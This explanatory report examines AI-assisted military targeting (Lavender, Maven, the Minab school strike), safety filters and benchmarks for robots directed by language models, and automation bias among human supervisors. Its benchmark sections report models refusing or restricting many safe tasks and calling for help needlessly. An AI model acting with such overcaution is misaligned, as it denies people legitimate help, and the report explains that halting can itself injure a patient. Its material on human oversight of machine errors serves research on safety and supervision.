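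People were supposed to catch such mistakes, but one officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers said they mainly checked whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in these roles. This check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man such as a police officer, a cousin or the new owner of a phone.

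The officers said the military often bombed people on the list in their homes at night and, in the first weeks, permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. By their account, wrongly listing one man could also kill his whole family.

The Israeli military rejected this description, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

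Part of this dispute is about wording, because a database that combines sources can also rank people. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) puts Lavender among the systems that draw inferences from data to classify people or objects. The substantive disagreement is over whether analysts examined each case. The military's rules may have required this review, and officers under pressure may have skipped it. The officers' accounts are more credible because they are detailed and include admissions about their own conduct, but the officers are anonymous and no independent body has audited the system. The 10% figure remains an allegation about one internal check.

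### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-led air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, in the country's south, killing mostly children.

Sources give different death tolls. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026), which describes a UN fact-finding mission's report, gives at least 156 people. An NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) gives at least 165. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 in all, according to Egypt Independent. Some lower figures count only children, such as the "more than 120" in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). The figures given as minimums are compatible with the higher totals.

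The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but there is strong evidence that it carried out the strike. The official NPR quoted said that a preliminary military assessment in March found the US at fault. In May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US was responsible. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November elections.

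According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school without properly checking what the building was, and that this failure went "beyond mere negligence". It rejected the possibility that the missiles hit the school by accident during an attack on the military site next door. The missiles' guidance worked, and the error was a false positive in the choice of target.

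Most accounts trace this false positive to old data. American forces believed the site was a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's ideological military force. The site had been separate from the base for years, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the separation was visible. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and public information showed a school there.

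Reports differ on why nobody corrected the record. Semafor says that reviewers with only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder describes an analyst's note about the site that never reached the people choosing targets, because the systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

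These accounts can all be true. A warning that the record was old would have given the reviewers reason to check the building, and a recent photograph or the analyst's note could then have shown them that it was now a school. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps.

### Whether AI played a part

Nobody has publicly established whether AI helped to select the school, but the US military did use AI in the campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. It lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. According to The Decoder,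 the software suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

Maven's record at recognising objects gives some reason to suspect it. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. But these figures are old. Somebody had recorded the site as a base long before, and no published evidence suggests that image recognition mistook the school for a military building.

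Former military officials told Semafor in March that people were to blame, because people had maintained the data that went into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missiles almost certainly flew to the coordinates they had been given, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and cannot correct the military's central intelligence databases, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

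The software may still have contributed. Maven may have taken the old record and ranked the site highly, so that it reached commanders sooner and seemed more authoritative than it should have. In that case the program would have processed its data correctly and still made the mistake more likely to kill. Planners may instead have copied the site from an existing list, with Maven adding nothing. To determine which happened, investigators would need a log of what the software displayed, who approved it, and when.

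Such a log may not exist. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, investigated an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped find targets for the more than 85 strikes that night. A spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication of AI in the targeting, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI was used in this strike. Al-Rawi was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it, so a software error may not have caused his death, even if software chose the car. But the military can't work out how often the AI was wrong if it doesn't know which strikes used it.

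### Whether to blame the institution or the speed

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues that the search for AI's role in Minab misses the main problem, a "deeply flawed decision-making process" for choosing targets. She points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. In both, she says, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

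If people make these mistakes without AI, removing the AI will not prevent them. Crootof would instead restore the Pentagon's effort to reduce civilian harm. In 2022, the department adopted a plan and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but it later eliminated the positions. She also wants a way to compensate civilians whom a military harms by accident, partly because the cost would give the military a reason to take more care.

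The opposing argument is that automated speed changes the risk even when humans make every individual mistake. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, notes that the US and Israel said they had hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war, more than the campaign against the Islamic State group hit in its first six months. Airwars quotes an American admiral as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000 people who did this work for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people checked 1,000 targets in an hour, each target would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's attention.

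Human Rights Watch adds that a military which chooses a faster method cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping checks. It wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards.

An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose that 1% of the sites in a database are wrongly marked as military. A staff that reviews 50 targets a day and catches 90% of these errors will approve a wrong target about once every 20 days. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day and the hurried staff catches only half of the errors, it will approve five wrong targets a day, or 100 times as many. The number of wrong targets rises 20-fold because there are more targets to review, and another fivefold because the checking is weaker. The institution is responsible for the quality of the database and for how many people check it, and the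 software makes neglecting these duties far more harmful.

Crootof accepts much of this. She writes that AI produces bad results "at unprecedented speed and scale", and she disagrees with Human Rights Watch mostly about what to fix first. The evidence so far favours her view in the Minab case. The record was wrong for years, and a planner working from a paper list could have sent a missile to the same coordinates. Militaries usually prepare their first day's targets in advance, so the pace of the war explains this strike less convincingly than it would explain one a week later. The best evidence against her view is the claim that officials ignored warnings for "expediency", but it doesn't show whether the software caused the hurry.

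In response, Central Command has worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of software changes, according to The Yeshiva World, so that Maven can flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. It also strengthened the rules for refreshing old targets before a strike. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review.

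This kind of check adds no targets, like a missile camera that can only cancel a strike. It would still depend on someone acting on the flag, and in Minab the platform had already displayed the warnings, if CNN's sources are right.

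## Robots directed by language models

In a targeting system such as Maven, people decide whether to act on the language model's output. Engineers now also connect language models directly to robots, which can move in response to a model's misreading of a camera image before anyone checks it.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup of water on a coaster, and an open laptop lies between the two. A vision-language model takes in the instruction and the latest camera images and outputs a next step, such as gripping the cup. Other software turns that step into motor commands, the cameras take new images, and the loop repeats until the cup is on the coaster.

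A language model can direct a robot in several ways. In robot tests by Anthropic, a language model wrote a control program, gave high-level commands to a separately trained movement model, or controlled the robot directly. Google divides the work between two models (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and tracks its progress. A vision-language-action model then converts images and instructions into motor commands, and it can control a humanoid's whole body.

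Language models are slow by the standards of robot control. Anthropic paused its simulator between calls to the model, because otherwise the model would have failed many direct-control tests by reacting too late. A robot can't pause the real world, so it needs faster software to react in time to a child who runs into its path.

A misclassification is also harder to trace than it was in Uber's car. A vision-language model can go from image to plan without labelling every object, so a bad plan may be the only sign of the mistake.

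### What each filter can detect

Engineers can place safety filters at several points between the instruction and the motors.

| Filter | What it examines | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The words of the instruction | An openly harmful request | An ordinary request that is dangerous in this particular room |
| Plan | The proposed step, ideally with camera images | Carrying water over a laptop | A hazard it misreads, or one that appears after it approves the step |
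| Motion | Positions, speeds and forces | A collision with a person the sensors detect | The meaning of the movement |

The instruction "Put the item on the left into the water on the right" sounds harmless, but the item may be a phone. A motion filter would not block the action either, because the arm can reach the water without hitting anything. Only a filter that identifies the phone and accounts for water damage can stop the robot. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and presents a set of three filters, or gates, for such cases.

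The task gate checks the instruction together with the current camera images and can end the task. The action gate checks each step before the robot carries it out. If it rejects a route over the laptop, the planner must propose another, such as a detour. The commit gate pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours, because a release that looked safe when the movement began may have become dangerous. Each gate gets a safety score between 0 and 1 from a separate model and allows the action only if the score exceeds a threshold.

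The reviews have to be quick. A task needed ten or more, and a general-purpose language model took about 20 seconds for each. With a faster model that only scores a fixed question, the reviews added about four seconds in total to a task that took about four minutes.

The gates use the robot's cameras and follow the same written safety policy as the planner. If a box hides a power strip from the cameras, neither the planner nor the gates can account for the strip. The commit gate covers only gripper opening and pouring, so no gate checks for other hazards that arise during a long movement.

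### Early tests of harmful instructions

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023, without operating a robot. The researchers told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of the scene, then asked it to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable.

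Of 31 harmful tasks, HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. All four accepted the task of moving a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach without permission. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes, apparently because they detected the offence only when it was named. Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the counts are rough.

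The researchers also tested two language models for discrimination. The models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. GPT-3.5 almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the disability. Such associations could be physically dangerous in a robot that decides whom to rescue first, which was one of the tasks in the study.

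Newer language models reject openly harmful goals far more reliably than earlier ones. In *SafeAgentBench*, a 2024 test with 750 tasks, even the most cautious system refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). In a November 2026 test with different tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never chose to proceed with a harmful goal. The remaining difficulties mostly involve ordinary requests that become dangerous because of the robot's surroundings.

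### Whether models understand physical danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark for this kind of judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) expanded it with scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and predict whether a proposed action would help.

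The best models of September 2025 identified the type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but top models scored 74% when judging whether an action was safe. Recognising risks in video was harder still, with an accuracy gap between text and video of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

The models did worst on a test of physical limits. Jindal and colleagues gave each model a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", showed it a picture and asked it to point to objects it could safely lift. Even the best model broke the rule in 38.6% of cases, and the worst in 75%. The models had considerable general knowledge of danger but applied it poorly to a particular robot's body.

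Timing is a separate skill. For each video, Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) reported an average error of 0.96 seconds on a different timing test, which included deciding when to stop pouring coffee. An error that large may spill some coffee, but it could be far too long if someone has started to fall.

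### Both errors in the same test

A robot that refuses every task would get a perfect score on a test that contains only dangerous tasks. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each of 1,512 household scenes one safe and one unsafe instruction. In one scene, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains.

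The 13 models in the main comparison, mostly from late 2025, approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. They judged both instructions correctly in 24.1% of pairs. Most often, a model gave both instructions the same verdict, which suggests that it had not predicted how each would change the scene.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models more choices than "safe" and "unsafe". A model could go ahead, go ahead with precautions, ask a question or refuse. Given a sequence of images from a task in progress, it could also correct a failure itself or call a person. To get full marks, it had to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next action.

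The first figure in each cell below is for 1,092 tasks with a single image, and the second is for 540 tasks with a sequence.

| Model | Fully correct | Went ahead when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called someone | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 4.6% / 3.4% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 6.5% / 7.0% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
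| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% / 52.8% | 5.2% / 10.2% | 47.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 37.3% / 13.1% | 64.7% / 23.2% | 1.9% / 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% / 27.4% | 7.0% / 0.0% | 17.4% / 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the existing models but got roughly two in five decisions wrong. The leading models rarely went ahead when they should not have, but they restricted many safe tasks. Safety training also made the small model more cautious. On sequences, it no longer went ahead when it should not have, but it restricted almost three-quarters of the safe tasks.

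Recognising a hazard also did not guarantee a good response. In sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra proposed inadequate handling 27.1% of the time even after it had identified the risk and chosen the right type of response.

These results seem to contradict *GuardianBench*, where models were too permissive. Any greater caution in newer models cannot fully explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro restricted 75.4% of the safe single-image tasks in *EmbodiSafety*, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview approved 92.5% of the safe instructions in *GuardianBench*. The choice of answers probably matters a lot. *EmbodiSafety* counts any response other than going ahead as a restriction, so a model that adds an unnecessary precaution gets the same mark as one that refuses, even though a robot that carries a cup too slowly is a much smaller nuisance than one that won't carry it.

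The scores also depend less on vision than they appear to. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the instruction, without the picture, it still made fully correct decisions on 32.3% of single-image tasks, compared with 50.3% with the picture. All the scenes came from a video generator, and the figures for restricted safe tasks in sequences are based on only 57 tasks, judging by the percentages.

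Even so, a restriction rate near 50% would be hard to live with. Suppose ten in every 1,000 requests to a home robot need some precaution. At Claude's single-image rates, the robot would wrongly go ahead about once in every 2,000 requests and restrict 487 safe tasks in every 1,000 requests. Its owner might well turn the filter off.

### What happens when the robot moves

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models act safely as well as answer questions about safety. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a real robot arm. Some tasks give the robot a harmful instruction. Others require it to find a safe route, react to a sudden event such as a cat jumping into a laundry basket, or remember an allergy the user mentioned earlier. A few tasks also test resistance to deliberate tampering. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as harmful if the robot caused harm or created a clear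 danger, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Model directing the robot | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with the gates | Harmful runs out of 13 on the real arm, without and with the gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2%, 0% | 2, 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5%, 1.4% | 5, 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1%, 5.8% | 2, 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3, 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2%, 12.7% | Not tested |
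| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10, 5 |

Without the gates, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The gates reduced harm for every model and raised the share of tasks each completed safely, because a rejected step usually led to a better plan. This is good evidence that a filter does not have to make a robot less useful if the robot can try again. But the same researchers designed the gates and the test, and 13 runs are too few to show that serious harm is rare.

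Some of the remaining harm came from poor control of the arm rather than misjudged risks. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 often moved it erratically. Both struck the tabletop, and Grok 4.7 also hit a camera on the robot's wrist. Zhu and colleagues left Luna out of the main physical tests for safety, so the real-arm results omit one of the most dangerous models. A filter that checks the purpose of an action can approve a sensible step that the robot then carries out badly.

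A robot can also have a low harm rate because it does very little. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm on a smaller set of simulated tasks but safely completed only 28.2% of them. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it failed to carry out even a safe instruction to put down a plate. *HazardArena* (2026) helps distinguish restraint from lack of skill by pairing safe and dangerous scenes that require the same movement. If a robot performs the movement only in the safe scene, lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it held back in the dangerous one.

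The leading models were much more hesitant on the real arm when people were nearby. With the gates, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks. All four failed at moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In simulation, the two GPT models rarely declined such tasks, so a simulated test would have overestimated how well they work alongside people.

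### When stopping is dangerous

A robot does little harm by refusing to hand over a knife. Azeem and colleagues go further and count any refusal of an acceptable task as safe, even if the refusal is undesirable. That rule is reasonable for making coffee, but not for fetching an inhaler during an asthma attack. It is also a poor rule for a task the robot has already begun.

Suppose a robot is helping a patient with weak legs from a bed to a wheelchair. Halfway there, while it is carrying most of the patient's weight, a camera filter mistakes a fold of sleeve for a finger in the robot's elbow joint. If the robot cuts power to its arms, the patient falls. If it freezes, the patient has to hold on until a nurse arrives, perhaps a minute later. The robot could instead lower the patient into the chair in five seconds.

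Suppose a crushed finger counts as 10 units of harm and a broken hip as 200, and freezing gives the patient a 30% chance of falling and breaking a hip. Freezing then has an expected harm of 60 units. If the filter's report has a 5% chance of being right, carrying on has an expected harm of 0.5 units. Even if a finger were certainly in the joint, carrying on would cause only 10 units of harm, so no detection threshold makes freezing the better choice. The simple cost rule for thresholds fails here because it assumes that a correct decision to stop does no harm.

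The robot therefore needs a different safe state (the condition it falls back to when something is wrong) at each stage of the task. Before the lift it can stand still, but during the lift it has to bring the patient to the nearest stable support. The right choice depends on how much weight the robot is bearing, which force sensors in its arms can measure. A filter that checks only the instruction does not receive that measurement.

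Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. This suits a robot tidying a warehouse, but a robot meant to lift patients would halt whenever it got near one. In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical applications, including healthcare and transport.

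Calling for help unnecessarily can also cause harm. In *EmbodiSafety*, Claude Opus 5.5 called a person in 22.2% of the cases where the robot could have corrected the failure itself. Safety training raised that figure for Qwen3.5-4B from 7.1% to 55.6%, although the trained model no longer tried to fix problems that required a person. An unnecessary call about a spilled drink wastes someone's time, but if the robot is holding a patient in mid-air, the danger depends on how quickly the nurse comes. Benchmarks rarely measure such delays, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists timed faults and dynamic disturbances among the gaps in existing tests.

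### Injuries involving humanoids

A humanoid robot has to balance, so it can be dangerous when it stops. If it loses power while standing, it may fall on someone. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a robot from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This is a sensible way to stop, even if it looks like fear, because a kneeling robot is stable and has less far to fall.

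In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, including collisions, hardware failures and falls. Safety standards had not kept up with the technology.

In June 2026, Herda reported in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* that a G1 humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree had kicked a small child in the stomach at a demonstration in China. The cause has not been established. The robot may have been repeating a programmed routine without checking for people, which would be a fault in the specification. A balance controller might also have swung the leg out to prevent a fall, or a sensor or motor might have failed. There is no good evidence that a language model chose the movement. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the robot's commands, its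 sensor readings and any operator instructions, all with accurate times.

Lawsuits may make such records public, but they can take years. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (July 2026) reports a case against Starship Technologies, whose wheeled delivery robot allegedly knocked down a parking attendant in Tempe in 2023. If claims over humanoids take as long, some injuries from 2025 and 2026 may not reach court until 2028 or 2029.

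## Why human supervisors miss the machine's errors

Many organisations rely on a human supervisor to correct the machine's mistakes before anyone is hurt. The supervisor can do this only if the job gives them a real chance to notice an error and act.

### What each kind of supervisor needs

Suppose a sentry gun guards a military base, and its software mistakes a road worker's shovel for a rifle. If a soldier has to approve each shot, the gun waits until the soldier presses a button. If the soldier can only veto shots, the gun fires after ten seconds unless the soldier stops it. An officer watching the same video at headquarters has no controls and can save the worker only by contacting the soldier in time.

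| What the person needs | Approves each action | Can veto an action | Only watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Video or another sensor that shows the shovel itself | The same, plus a clear signal that the gun is about to fire | The same as for a veto |
| Time | Enough to examine the evidence while the gun waits | Under ten seconds, including the delay before a stop command works | Enough to call the soldier, who then needs time to act |
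| Understanding | Which objects the software confuses, and what its score means | The same, plus the last moment at which stopping works | What normal operation looks like, and whom to call |
| Authority | To refuse without proving the software wrong | To stop the gun without asking permission | To make the soldier act on the call |

The supervisor needs all four at once. If each is independently present in 90% of cases, all four are present in only about two-thirds of cases.

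Of the things a supervisor needs, independent information is the easiest to overlook. A box on the screen marked "armed person, 94%" repeats the software's conclusion and gives the soldier no way to check it. A supervisor who sees only what the software has flagged can catch false positives but not false negatives. War on the Rocks (2026) describes how software may also narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make. This differs from the more familiar case, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and chooses the wrong one because the software recommended it.

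A veto also gives no protection when the supervisor hesitates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A hesitant soldier is therefore likely to do nothing, which kills the road worker unless the machine needs approval before it attacks.

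Requiring a soldier's approval prevents a gun from firing while the soldier is away from the screen, which a veto does not do. But the requirement makes little difference if the soldier approves everything. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is "pretty superficial" if the human merely rubber-stamps the output.

### A ten-second decision

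Here is how the soldier might spend the time before the gun fires. The durations are invented, but ten seconds is a realistic limit for an experiment, because the aircraft tests described below allowed seven or ten seconds per aircraft.

| Step | Time needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and find the man on the screen | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Read the label and score | 1.5 s | 3 s |
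| Look at the live image | 3 s | 6 s |
| Decide and press the button | 1 s | 7 s |
| Check a map for roadworks, homes and friendly patrols | 5 s | 12 s |
| Replay the previous ten seconds of video | 10 s | 22 s |

The first four steps leave the soldier three seconds, too little time to check the map or watch the replay. Yet the map could show roadworks, and the replay could show the man digging. If a second alert arrives at the same moment as the first, the soldier has three seconds for it, only enough to read the label.

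One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which would not be enough to cover the whole list. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

### What happens when the machine disagrees

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output when it deserves trust, and it can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew, under extreme stress, had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

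*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on automation bias with a simulated drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, which admitted that it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

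| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Random agreement from the robot raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

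Deferring to the robot may have been reasonable, given how participants rated it. When two observers disagree about a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is more likely to be right, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. They were wrong to rate a robot that answered at random so highly, but they had little chance to discover this because nobody told them which answers were correct. The robot contradicted them about six times in 12. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have contradicted a typical laboratory participant about four times, and few people could notice that difference.

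Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but the symbol had already disappeared. Extra time is of little use to a supervisor who has no further evidence to examine. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military target identification, and they did not recruit people with military expertise.

### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

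They changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. This rate looks much lower than in Holbrook's experiments, but it includes the roughly half of trials in which the adviser agreed with them. If they almost never changed an answer after agreement, they changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements.

Experience with AI had a modest effect on how often people changed their answers after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. The estimate for experts is the least certain, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly. Skill at the task also mattered. People who failed every practice round changed more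 than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always an error. Kahn and colleagues counted the errors when they repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, on the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

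The paper's unadjusted figures are 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to count every easier trial with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The same problem affects its finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, that figure seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change, so it is poor evidence of algorithm aversion.

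### Soldiers who ignore the software

Trainee officers in Australia paid even less attention to AI. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed them video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached a friendly soldier. The trainees aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Each clip had correct labels that imitated AI software, wrong ones, or none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on the 54 trainees who saw clear video or the 27 others who saw a darker, blurred version.

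The trainees ignored the labels but still made dangerous mistakes. The statistical model estimated that, with clear video, they had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32% chance when he held an unusually shaped camera. A correct label could have prevented many of the mistaken shots, but it had no measurable effect. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

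The largest military study also found distrust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. He found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study.

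The comparison with human officers does not show whether the soldiers trusted the software too much. Someone who approved 60% of an analyst's bad recommendations and 50% of a machine's would show algorithm aversion but would still approve half of the machine's mistakes.

People may defer to the machine when their own evidence is weak and trust their eyes when they can see for themselves, which would largely reconcile these results. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, while the Australian trainees watched the stranger throughout. The studies also differ in their participants and tasks, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, an officer who approves names from a list is more like Holbrook's participants, because a name gives the officer nothing to check by eye.

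Asking supervisors whether they defer to the machine is unreliable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly. But people may not notice its influence, and the Australian trainees were highly confident even when wrong. No experiment reproduced the pressure from a commander who expects dozens of approvals a day, and there seems to be no comparable experiment with police officers.

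### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

A more accurate machine is harder to supervise. If the software makes one mistake in every 1,000 outputs, a supervisor who reviews 50 a day will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. On the other days, checking carefully produces the same result as not checking. The Uber safety driver in Tempe had this kind of job.

When errors are rare, supervisors also learn to distrust their own doubts. Suppose an attentive supervisor suspects 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. In 1,000 outputs with one mistake, the supervisor would have, on average, about 50 groundless suspicions and 0.8 justified ones. About 98% of the doubts would be groundless, so the supervisor would probably stop objecting. If the software made 50 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, nearly half of the same supervisor's doubts would be justified.

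A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Making the software worse to keep supervisors alert would let more mistakes through. If the software makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 outputs and the supervisor catches 80%, ten get through. If it makes one mistake per 1,000 outputs and the bored supervisor catches only 10%, an average of 0.9 get through. The supervisor then catches only 0.1 mistakes per 1,000 outputs. A safety case based on the old 80% catch rate would put the number getting through at 0.2, which is too low by a factor of 4.5.

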